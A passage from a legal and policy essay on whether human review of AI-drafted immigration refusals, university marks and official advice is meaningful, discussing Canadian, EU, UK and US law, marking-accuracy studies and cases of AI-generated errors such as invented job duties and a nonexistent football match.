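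Later applicants have mostly failed when they challenged the use of Chinook, but some have won by challenging the officer's reasons. In the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), which concerned another refused work permit, Karas and Asadi explain that Afzal Raja's challenge to Chinook failed because he had no evidence that the tool made the officer overlook anything important. In two other 2023 cases, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond set aside refusals of study permits. On his approach, officers may use stock phrases, but the court has to be able to see that they considered the applicant's own facts. In *Khosravi* he also warned, in terms that closely fit the invented fee case, that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, though he did not find that this had happened.

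*Mehrara* is the most thorough of these rulings. Fatemah Mehrara had a background in chemical engineering and ran a production business until the pandemic halted it. She wanted a master's degree in management from Canada to help her run such a business better. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this and refused her application. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why that doubt outweighed her detailed account, and he ordered a different officer to decide again.

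But Battista rejected her argument about Chinook. Courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence, since otherwise officials would have to discuss every document in writing. Mehrara wanted the court to drop that presumption whenever an officer had used Chinook. Battista pointed out that applicants can already rebut it by showing that the reasons ignore something important. He also gave no weight to the applicants' estimate of how little time the officer had spent, because it rested on untested assumptions. Evidence of the time spent on a particular file is hard to get. A lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of under two minutes on each application for temporary residence, but even if that average is right, it doesn't show how long an officer spent on any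 one file.

The reasons-first approach helps applicants because they can win without learning anything about the software. The fee applicant whose file contained the employer's letter could point out that the refusal never mentions it. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a case in which a division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board supported its ruling against a refugee by quoting a Federal Court judgment that does not exist. In November 2026, in *Horvath*, Justice Grant sent the case back, partly because of the invented quotation, although he found it "completely unclear" where it had come from. Nobody had suggested in court that AI was involved, the refugee's own lawyer attributed the error to carelessness, and the board directs its members not to use AI in their decisions.

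The approach works less well when a language model writes the reasons. In *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, generic text showed that the officers had not reviewed the files carefully. A language model can produce a paragraph that mentions every document in the file and gives a plausible answer to each, even if the officer has opened none of them. A judge would see such reasons as evidence of careful review.

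Some of Battista's reasoning suggests that AI drafts need different treatment. He held that the government did not have to produce Chinook's working notes and spreadsheets because the tool, at least in its current form, did not rework or characterise the evidence. A generative summary does rework and characterise evidence. He also warned that the department's daily deletion of the tool's material might not be best practice and might matter more in other cases.

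For now an applicant faces a circular problem. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reads *Mehrara* to mean that officials need not disclose details unless the reasons suggest that a tool was used in a way that undermined the decision. Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that the applicant must prove the tool's effect, but the department holds the information. In *Hussein* (2025), as Karas recounts, the same court held that counsel who use generative AI must disclose it and have a human verify the output. The immigration cases impose no equivalent duty on the officer who writes a refusal.

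### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

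Refusing a residence permit clearly has a legal effect. It is less certain whether a mark affects a student significantly enough to count. One essay mark in a first-year module may not, but a mark that decides the class of a degree is much more likely to.

An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by having somebody click a button at the end. The EU's data-protection regulators said in joint guidelines in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They said the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied a similar idea in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part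 had been more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

The Canadian judge in *Haghshenas* found that an officer had made the decision and did not inquire further. The Dutch judges, by contrast, asked what the staff had contributed and counted the lack of an answer against the company.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-reference company. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information, and the applicant wanted to know how the company had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only prepared information and that its clients made the decisions. The lender, however, would not have known how the score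 worked.

The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, the person could not use Article 22 against the company that produced the decisive score, or get a useful explanation from the lender.

A later human step did not take the earlier output outside the rule, which should make organisations that rely on AI drafts uncomfortable. Karina Juma, an immigration lawyer quoted in Mach's report on automated tools, makes a similar argument about Canada, where she practises. She contends that if software presents a file in a way that leads to a different outcome, it is in effect making a recommendation or decision for the officer.

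The ruling's reach is less clear. It concerned a numerical prediction that one company passed to another. A mark of 58 from a supplier's tool is similar, but a one-page summary is less so, even when it settles the outcome just as firmly. A court would also have to decide what counts as drawing "strongly" on a draft. If lecturers keep 97% of a tool's marks, they may be deferring to it, or the tool may usually be right. Agreement with drafts that were wrong would be better evidence of deference.

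### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

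The definition is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", since a token reviewer no longer counts. But outside sensitive categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, the Act mostly drops the old restriction on automated decisions and relies on safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British university that finds its staff were reviewing drafts only as a formality has therefore not necessarily acted unlawfully, but it has been making automated decisions without admitting it, and its students have probably missed safeguards they were owed.

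The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, partly explains it in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. The regulator expects reviewers to check a system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should have real influence over the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the system. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other factors.

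An admissions officer who sees only the summary and the draft letter would have trouble meeting that last expectation, as would a conscientious officer with a target of one file a minute. The Dutch data-protection authority, which consulted on its own guidance in 2025, gives these conditions more weight. It groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, so they cover the screen and the workload as well as the reviewer. Both documents are guidance, and a court could take a different view, but they are the most detailed official descriptions of what a reviewer is supposed to do.

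### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 22 and its British replacement apply to decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI systems. The Act's duties apply even if a person clearly makes the final decision. The strictest duties cover the uses it lists as "high-risk". In education, these include determining access or admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education somebody should receive, and monitoring students for cheating in tests. In public services, they include assessing eligibility for essential benefits and services. The list also includes examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

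The Act clearly covers only one of the three invented cases, the marking tool. The fee ruling affects what students pay, not whether they are admitted, so it may fall outside the education category. The council's general assistant answers a legal question about data sharing, a use the Act does not list.

A supplier can treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. An app that tidies up a lecturer's dictated feedback might well qualify. Suppliers of summarising tools will be tempted to call their products preparatory, but there is good reason to doubt that claim, because a summary can omit important evidence, as the one that left out the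 employer's letter did.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

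None of this yet binds a university or a benefits office. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, they will concern whether a reviewer was equipped to oversee the system in general, so an institution could comply with both articles even if an officer did not read a particular file.

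### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked as a research fellow at McMaster University in Ontario. The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March. According to the refusal letter, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter listed duties, including wiring control circuits and building robot panels, that had nothing to do with her job or with what she had submitted, as Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) recounts from the Star's report.

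The letter ended with a disclaimer, which the Star believed was the department's first explicit reference to generative AI in an immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, reproduces the newspaper's account. According to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all the generated content, and generative AI had not made or recommended a decision. The department repeated that a human officer had made the decision.

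Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's column published on 7 April, reports the reopening but no new decision or court ruling.

Vukelic believes the AI hallucinated the job description. That is the most likely explanation, given the disclaimer, but there are others. Moving2Canada, a commercial site for immigrants, reports that the letter referred to a completely different occupation code from the one in her application. An officer or an ordinary database could have attached the wrong code, or text from another person's file could have ended up in hers. Vukelic said he would love to see what the officer saw.

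The department's rules do not make the officer's part any clearer. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), its briefing for the minister that month, states that the department does not allow generative AI in support of decisions on applications. The same briefing lists generative AI for creating summaries among the technologies in use, and describes a new internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis. These statements can be consistent only if a summary of an applicant's file does not support the decision on it. Canada's directive on automated decisions covers such summaries and treats them as supporting the decision.

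One of the disclaimer's two claims is that an officer verified the generated content. If that is true, and the content included the false duties, then the officer compared a description of electrical work with an immunologist's file and approved it. It seems more plausible that the officer checked only that the letter made sense and never went back to the application. The letter did make sense on its own, since it refused the application because the duties it listed did not match the claimed experience.

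For the same reason, the second claim offers little reassurance. The AI may have determined the refusal without recommending anything, as the one-page summary could in the fee case.

European and British law do not apply to a Canadian refusal, but their tests depend on facts that the disclaimer mostly does not establish.

| Legal test | What it would need to know about the review | What is public |
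|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*, majority | Whether an authorised officer reached a conclusion on the application | The department maintains that an officer decided |
| *Pintarich*, dissent | Whether the letter went out in the normal way and looked like a decision | It was a formal refusal letter |
| Canadian reasonableness review | Whether the reasons fit the evidence in the file | The duties in the letter were not in the application |
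| Article 22 and the UK's 2025 Act | What the officer read, how long they had, and whether they could depart from the draft | An officer "verified" the content |
| SCHUFA | How strongly officers draw on generated text when they decide | Nothing |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the officer had the training, authority and support to question the output | IRCC trains officers on its automated tools in general |

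Adé's best argument in a Canadian court would be that the refusal relied on facts that aren't in her file, because that argument requires the least information. Powell notes that a court can set aside such a refusal, and a judge could do so by comparing the letter with the application. The officer's conduct might never come up, so Adé could win her case without learning whether anybody had read her file the first time.

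An argument about delegation would help her even less. The department's briefing cites section 186.1 of the immigration act, which permits an automated system to make decisions, so the refusal would not exceed the department's powers merely because no human was involved. The promise that officers make every refusal comes from the department's policy. An applicant could cite a breach of that promise in court, but *Haghshenas* suggests that a judge would turn fairly quickly to whether the reasons were any good.

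The data-protection tests would cover the officer's conduct, but applying them would require records. A log could show whether the officer opened the employment letters and how long passed before approval. An earlier version of the text could show whether the officer changed it. The department may have kept neither, since it deleted Chinook's material every day.

The disclaimer on Adé's letter, as the Star reported it, referred only to "an officer". But under a practice notice from the IRB, Canada's refugee tribunal, parties appearing before it who use AI to generate or materially change text in a document must declare it and name the person who reviewed and verified the content.

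## Grades and academic judgement

A student in England or Wales who thinks an essay marked 58 deserved 62 cannot get anyone outside the university to check the mark against the essay, whereas Canadian courts can check a refusal against the applicant's file. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in both countries, may not consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, and the courts decline to re-mark work. Universities have this freedom because marking takes expertise, but it is less clear that they keep it when an AI system proposes the mark.

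### What the adjudicator can review

Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from reviewing academic judgement but doesn't define the term. The working definition, from the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, is a judgement "about a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A judgement does not qualify merely because an academic made it. Judgements about marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify. The OIA can still examine the facts, whether the procedure was fair, whether the university followed it, how the university handled the evidence, and whether there was bias. It can also examine opinions that academics gave outside their own field.

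A student given a 58 cannot ask the OIA to decide whether the essay was worth 62. But if the university requires lecturers to read each essay before they look at the tool's mark, the student can ask the OIA whether the lecturer did so.

In May 2026 the OIA began consulting on a shorter set of rules. The draft describes academic judgement as a decision that "can only be made by someone who has the appropriate academic expertise". In *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, Jim Dickinson, an associate editor at the higher-education site Wonkhe, argues that the new wording should help students because universities tend to over-claim academic judgement to shut complaints down. He also warns that the draft gives a thinner list of what remains open to review. The consultation has closed, and according to the OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026), final proposals were to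 go to its board later in the year.

American courts have reached a similar position without a statute. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a medical school's dismissal of a student for poor clinical work. It compared the decision to a professor's choice of a grade, which calls for "an expert evaluation of cumulative information" that courts are badly placed to make. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court also upheld the dismissal of a student who had failed an important medical examination. But it said judges may override an academic decision that departs so far from accepted norms as to show that whoever made it "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

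An AI-generated mark that nobody reviewed seems to be that kind of failure to exercise academic judgement. An American student would have trouble showing this, because the Court expected the failure to be evident from the decision itself, and a 58 for an essay worth 62 looks normal.

### Feedback on an MBA dissertation

In 2025 the OIA decided a complaint from an MBA student who found the feedback on a dissertation too generic to be useful (*AI and academic misconduct*, 2025). An AI-detection tool had flagged part of the feedback as AI-written, so the student asked the university to reconsider the work and provide more detail. The university replied that nobody had used AI. It said that its markers followed a standard scheme and filled in a template, and that it saw no change of style between the flagged passages and the rest.

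The OIA decided against the student. It thought the university could reasonably trust the marker's account of how they had marked the work over the detector's result. It treated the complaint about the quality of the feedback as a challenge to academic judgement, which it could not consider. It also noted that the dissertation had two markers and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

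The OIA could therefore consider evidence about how the marker had worked, even though it could not judge the quality of the marking. Because it accepted the marker's account, it didn't have to decide what would follow if AI had written the feedback or proposed the mark.

### The case that universities could lose their protection

Dickinson took up that point in October 2026, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). Set out in steps, the argument is:

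1. The bar on reviewing marks protects the opinion of an academic expert.
2. Whether an expert formed an opinion about a piece of work is a question of fact, and the OIA can look at facts.
3. A marker who adopts an AI system's mark may not have formed one.
4. So the OIA may be able to look into an adopted mark that it would otherwise have to leave alone.

One could object that the OIA's definition covers any question that needs expert judgement, whether or not an expert answered it. How many marks an essay deserves is such a question, so the protection would also cover an AI mark. Dickinson relies on the word "someone" in the draft rules, which suggests a person who actually made the decision, but that sentence can be read either way. A definition in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* supports Dickinson more clearly. It refers to the knowledge and expertise that staff and external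 examiners "draw upon in reaching an academic decision", and a marker who accepts a draft without reading it does not draw on any.

The objection limits what the student could win more than it limits the right to complain. The Act excludes a complaint only "to the extent that" it relates to academic judgement, so the OIA can consider one part of a complaint and leave out another. It could not consider a claim that an essay deserved 62, but it could consider a claim that nobody qualified had marked the essay, because that is an allegation about what happened, like the one the MBA student made. If that were true, the natural remedy would be for the university to have the essay marked by someone qualified, and the OIA would not need to form an opinion on the result. Universities would still decide marks, but could no longer end such a complaint by citing academic judgement.

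The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a marker who adopts an AI mark may have formed no opinion of the work. Dickinson argues that a number already on the page becomes the default and that disagreeing with it takes effort, and cites a Greek experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct an unduly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it. Dickinson also quotes Ofqual, England's exams regulator, as saying that proper human review of every answer leaves "no efficiency gain". On this view, if the university saves time, the marker has probably not formed their own opinion.

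That doesn't quite follow, because a lecturer can save time on writing feedback while still reading every essay. A lecturer influenced by the tool's draft has still read the essay and judged it, though not as well as they might have. Dickinson's argument works against a marker who never reads the essay, but it is much weaker against one who reads it and is swayed by the draft. The second kind of marker is probably more common and certainly harder to catch.

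### Marks that no expert worked out from scratch

Universities already release many marks that the person signing them did not work out alone, so the argument would be too broad if it ruled them all out.

A second marker who can see the first marker's number and comments may be anchored by them, but the mark is still an academic judgement because the first marker has read the essay and formed a view. The chair of an examination board can sign off a spreadsheet of marks for the same reason. When an AI tool supplies the first mark, the lecturer appears to be in the position of a second marker but is the only expert involved. If the lecturer just agrees with the tool, the mark has no earlier expert judgement to rest on.

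On large courses, postgraduate assistants often do much of the marking and the lecturer in charge reads a sample. The marks outside that sample are academic judgements only if the assistants who read the essays know the subject. The lecturer's signature cannot make them so, because the lecturer has never seen those essays. If a language model replaces the assistants and the lecturer still reads only a sample, no expert reads most of the essays.

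Human markers don't always read carefully either. Wonkhe's *Academic judgement now that's magic* recalls academics complaining that their workload model allowed 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay. Reading it at about 240 words a minute takes over eight minutes, which leaves less than seven for the grade and comments. The article imagines a judge telling a university that it needed to take more care to claim the protection given to academic judgement. If a hurried 15 minutes is enough for that protection, the same 15 minutes spent with the essay and an AI draft should be enough too. Using AI would then matter only as evidence of whether the marker read and thought about the essay.

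Multiple-choice tests are a harder case for Dickinson, because a computer marks them without any expert judging individual papers, and this seems unobjectionable. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* exempts automated quizzes from its rules on AI on the grounds that academics have already used their judgement in programming the rubric. So experts don't have to look at every script if they have settled in advance everything that takes expertise.

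A university might say the same of an AI marker with a detailed rubric. That is at least arguable for weekly coding exercises like Robert Chatley's at Imperial, but much less convincing for essays. Anyone who applies an answer key gets the same score, while a rubric that rewards "critical engagement with the literature" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They had three language models mark psychology essays with and without the university's full rubric. The rubric brought no model's marks closer to the human marks, and it moved one model's further away by more than a mark per essay on average. The judgement the academics had put into the rubric apparently did little to guide the models.

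A narrower version of Dickinson's argument holds. A mark is an academic judgement if experts made every decision about it that required expertise, whether before or after the student wrote the work. An AI mark on an essay that no expert has read fails this test. The OIA has not yet published a decision that applies this test.

### What regulators and universities allow

A-level students have firmer protection than undergraduates. Ofqual regulates GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications, and an exam board that let AI alone determine a student's mark would break Ofqual's rules. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson explains that the ban follows from a requirement for human judgement in marking decisions and from the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency.

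Williamson also applies the ban to AI as the "primary" marker, and says this could include cases where a human second-marks every script. On that reading, an exam board could not have the tool propose a mark and a lecturer approve it, as in the invented essay case.

The paper also notes that even experts struggle to explain how a language model arrived at a particular mark. Agreement with human markers is not enough to show that a system is valid, because the marks must also reflect what the examination is meant to assess. Whether a generative model's marks do this is unknown until somebody investigates. Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications and asks for evidence specific to each one. Ofqual does, however, encourage work on using AI to check human marks. How much human involvement is enough for accountability remains a key regulatory question, according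 to the paper.

Universities set their own rules. Gordon and Walker's *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (2025) sets out terms for a 2025/26 pilot at the London School of Economics (LSE). The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback* dates from May 2026, and the University of Reading's *AI in Assessment & Feedback* sets out its current practical boundaries. In *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026), doctoral researcher Biranchi Poudyal summarises the rules at Melbourne and Sydney.

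| University | What AI may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LSE | Turn a marker's notes into feedback, look for patterns across feedback | No AI-generated marks outside quizzes and similar tests; staff normally do the primary reading |
| Exeter | Correct, soften or restructure a marker's feedback | A subject expert reads the work and approves any AI output |
| Birmingham | Support grading, moderation and feedback | Prior permission; external examiners see samples if the work counts towards the degree |
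| Reading | Improve feedback once staff have judged the work | AI must not determine marks; staff may not upload student work |
| Melbourne | Support staff in evaluating students' work | Staff review the output |
| Sydney | Assist with feedback and with practice assessments | No AI-driven marks in assessments that count |

Birmingham and Melbourne allow AI a more direct role in marking than the rules at LSE and Reading or Exeter's list of approved uses do. Responsibility for academic judgement hardly varies across the five universities. LSE, Birmingham, Reading and Melbourne leave it with academic staff, and Exeter requires a subject expert to confirm that marks and feedback are accurate.

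The rules at LSE, Exeter and Reading set no minimum time for reading an essay and do not offer markers a lighter workload. In one of LSE's model scenarios, a lecturer has more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks. Ten seven-hour days allow at most 42 minutes an essay, if the lecturer does nothing else. The lecturer reads each essay, notes which criteria it meets and how well, and gives the anonymised notes to Copilot, which writes them up as feedback for the lecturer to revise. This saves typing, but the lecturer still has to judge each essay, so Dickinson's argument barely applies.

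Markers at Birmingham are more exposed to blame. A college's director of education gives permission to use AI for grading, but the lecturer is responsible for every resulting judgement. If the department then plans marking hours around the time the tool should save, it limits how carefully the lecturer can check those judgements. External examiners see samples, so they may notice a pattern of bad marks but will miss most individual ones.

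The University of Leicester argues that students have an implicit guarantee of assessment by "trained, human experts". *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, calls such commitments across the sector laudable but deeply hypocritical after decades of disputes over pay and working conditions. That may be unfair to the people who write AI guidance, who rarely control pay, but a rule against relying on AI does not reduce the workload that makes relying on it attractive.

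A software update can also lead a university to break its own rules. Poudyal imagines a tool that a university approved only for preparing feedback. An update lets it propose grades and upload them, and the lecturer still clicks "Confirm". Poudyal wants universities to require fresh academic approval whenever an update changes a tool's influence on assessment. Without that, a lecturer could end up reviewing AI marks even though the university never decided to use AI for marking.

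LSE will not accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback "appropriately". But a student can dispute whether the use was appropriate, which depends partly on who read the essay.

### How closely AI marks match human marks

All this would matter less if AI marks were nearly always right. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026, tested AI marking on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had volunteered. The essays came from coursework and examinations at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, and already had official marks. The team averaged the marks from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, giving more weight to the models that had been more accurate at each university.

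| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average gap between AI and human marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

These percentages look worse when compared with giving every essay the same mark. In the October paper by Corsi and colleagues, which analyses the same essays in more detail, 53% of the test essays at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan had a human mark in the 60s. A lecturer who gave every essay 65 without reading it would have matched the official class that often, and at Manchester Metropolitan would have done about as well as the three models combined. The models did detect some differences in quality, since they tended to rank better essays higher. But their combined ranking at Manchester Metropolitan scored only 0.39, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the human markers and 0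 means no relation.

The researchers also chose the models' instructions more carefully than many departments would. They tried 27 versions on 153 of the essays, kept the best version for each model, and used the other 608 essays for the test. Changing the instructions shifted one model's typical error by more than three marks, and no version was best for all three models.

The models' main fault was bunching their marks in the middle. Where human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models on average put them only 2.5 to 3 apart. They gave first-class essays about 12 marks too few and essays below 50 nearly 12 too many. Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching improved none of them. In the range from 60 to 64, the average error was 3.8 marks, so the invented 58 for an essay worth 62 would be an ordinary error. A lecturer who suspects that a draft mark is harsh and adds three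 or four marks would correct that error but leave many first-class essays in the upper second.

In August, Times Higher Education reported on a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than humans, whereas these models gave lower ones on average. Both results could be right, because a marker that pulls every mark towards 60 will raise the average of a weak class and lower that of a strong one.

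Human markers also disagree, and the official mark is an imperfect measure of an essay's quality. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and was lower on optional ones. A 1990 study of blind double marking of university examination answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, within the human range, but no model reached 0.47 at either of the other universities.

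Some of the bunching would therefore appear with any second marker. A very high mark may be partly due to a generous marker, and another person would tend to give the same essay less. If two markers spread their marks equally widely and their marks correlate at *r*, a 10-mark gap from one predicts a gap of 10 × *r* from the other. The human correlations on compulsory units imply gaps of 4.7 to 9.3 marks. The models' gaps of 2.5 to 3 marks are well below that, so noise in the human marks cannot explain all of the bunching.

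The AI marks were also more closely tied to style. Measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with which university the essay came from, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human ones. Longer essays tended to get higher marks from both humans and models, but complex sentences were associated with higher marks only from the models. Since such features vary with students' language background and schooling, the researchers worry that AI marking could favour some students for reasons unrelated to attainment.

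A second AI model is a poor substitute for a second marker. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. If a lecturer runs an essay they are unsure about through another company's model and gets roughly the same mark, that is little evidence that the mark is right.

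Consistency is the better argument for AI marking. Sarpong, in *AI no substitute for human judgement*, thinks that academics who review AI-generated critiques may not save much time but will maintain a rigour that nobody can sustain when marking a large pile of scripts by hand. OpRaise supports part of this. When the team had the models re-mark 100 essays with randomness at its lowest setting, Gemini and Claude gave the same mark at least 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. Tired people surely do worse, but the models were just as consistent in undermarking the best work, and a reviewer who trusts the draft because the model is consistent will pass that error on.

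The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. It covers one subject and only students who chose to take part. Each essay has a single official mark, so the study cannot show how closely two human markers would have agreed on these essays. The team gave the models no examples of marked work, which might have improved their marking, and privacy rules and technical limits kept it from using Google's larger models. All three companies have released newer models since the marking in March 2026. The October paper reanalyses the same marks, so it cannot show whether the newer models still bunch their marks.

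Exeter expects its markers to confirm that marks are free of bias. A lecturer checking one essay against one draft mark can't detect bunching, because a 61 for a first-class essay looks like any other 61. It shows only when someone compares many AI marks with marks that people gave independently. OpRaise recommends that each university make this comparison on its own essays before it uses a system and keep monitoring the results, which is a job for whoever approves the tool.

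## Policy interpretations and compliance advice that others rely on

A mark or a fee ruling changes someone's position as soon as it takes effect, but official advice changes nothing until another person acts on it. In the hypothetical data-sharing case, the information officer advises that the council may send tenants' names to a debt charity, and the housing manager then decides to send them. Formally, the decision is the manager's alone. But the manager asked because they didn't know the law, so they have no knowledge of their own to check the answer against, and the advice in effect settles the matter.

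Wrong advice can also spread further than a wrong decision. If the officer saves the answer as council guidance, every manager who looks it up may repeat the mistake.

### Who owes what

The drafter, the person who puts the question to the AI system and passes on its answer, has to verify that answer. In the data-sharing case, this means opening the statute at the section the draft cites and checking that it supports the answer. The drafter is better placed to do this than anyone later in the chain, because only the drafter knows that an AI system wrote the text and what the question was.

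The adviser has to be able to defend text issued under their office's name. If the manager asks why the transfer needs a written agreement with the charity, the adviser should be able to explain why without mentioning the software. Here the information officer is both drafter and adviser, but in larger organisations a junior employee often does the research and a senior one presents it.

The manager making the decision cannot be expected to redo the legal work, since that would make the adviser pointless. But the manager can ask which provision the advice rests on, who read it and how sure they are. Even someone who knows no data-protection law can notice when nobody can answer these questions.

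### When wrong advice brings a remedy

People who lose out by following wrong official advice can only sometimes get a remedy. English law offers two main routes.

People who rely on careless advice may be able to claim compensation. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, received a favourable answer and lost money when the client collapsed. The House of Lords accepted that a careless adviser can owe compensation to somebody who reasonably relied on the advice, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), an environmental health officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive building work, most of which the law did not require. The Court of Appeal held the council liable.

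The other route is to hold the public body to an assurance it has given, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In the tax case *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the High Court held that the taxpayer must have disclosed everything relevant and that the assurance must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". An AI draft full of "generally" and "in most cases" would probably fail that test. Courts also usually will not hold a public body to an assurance that it has no legal power to honour.

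American law is stricter still where public money is involved. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder, drew a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. A navy employee told him the wrong limit, based on rules that Congress had already changed. He took on overtime, went over the real limit and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.

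An assurance is hardest to enforce when the adviser has misstated the law, and a language model makes this kind of mistake when it cites a section number that does not exist.

None of these rules depends on whether AI drafted the advice. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, suggests that tribunals will treat a chatbot's words as the organisation's own. The chatbot on the airline's website told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling, but another page of the site said he could not. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

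A disclaimer might protect a public body, as it protected the bank, but since 1977 English statute has required such disclaimers to be reasonable. A council would have some difficulty defending one that told people to check every answer if it had set up the service so that they wouldn't have to.

These remedies are available only to someone who relied on the advice. The tenants whose names went to the charity did not rely on it, so they would have to complain about the transfer itself. The council could not excuse an unlawful transfer by pointing to its own officer's advice.

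### How a search result became police intelligence

The best-documented case of AI-generated advice going wrong in a British public body concerns a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which the council convenes and chairs, includes the police, the fire service and others, and advises on safety at sports grounds. On the advice of West Midlands Police, it recommended that no Maccabi fans attend. A police report to the group referred to an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham United that never took place.

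In a letter to MPs on 15 January 2026, the chief constable explained how the match got into the written report to the advisory group (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain and emailed the results to the silver commander, who was in charge of the tactical plan and noted the match in it. On 17 September, the intelligence manager briefed the gold group, which set the strategy, on the match at its first meeting. The report, dated 23 October, then included the match with a competition and a date.

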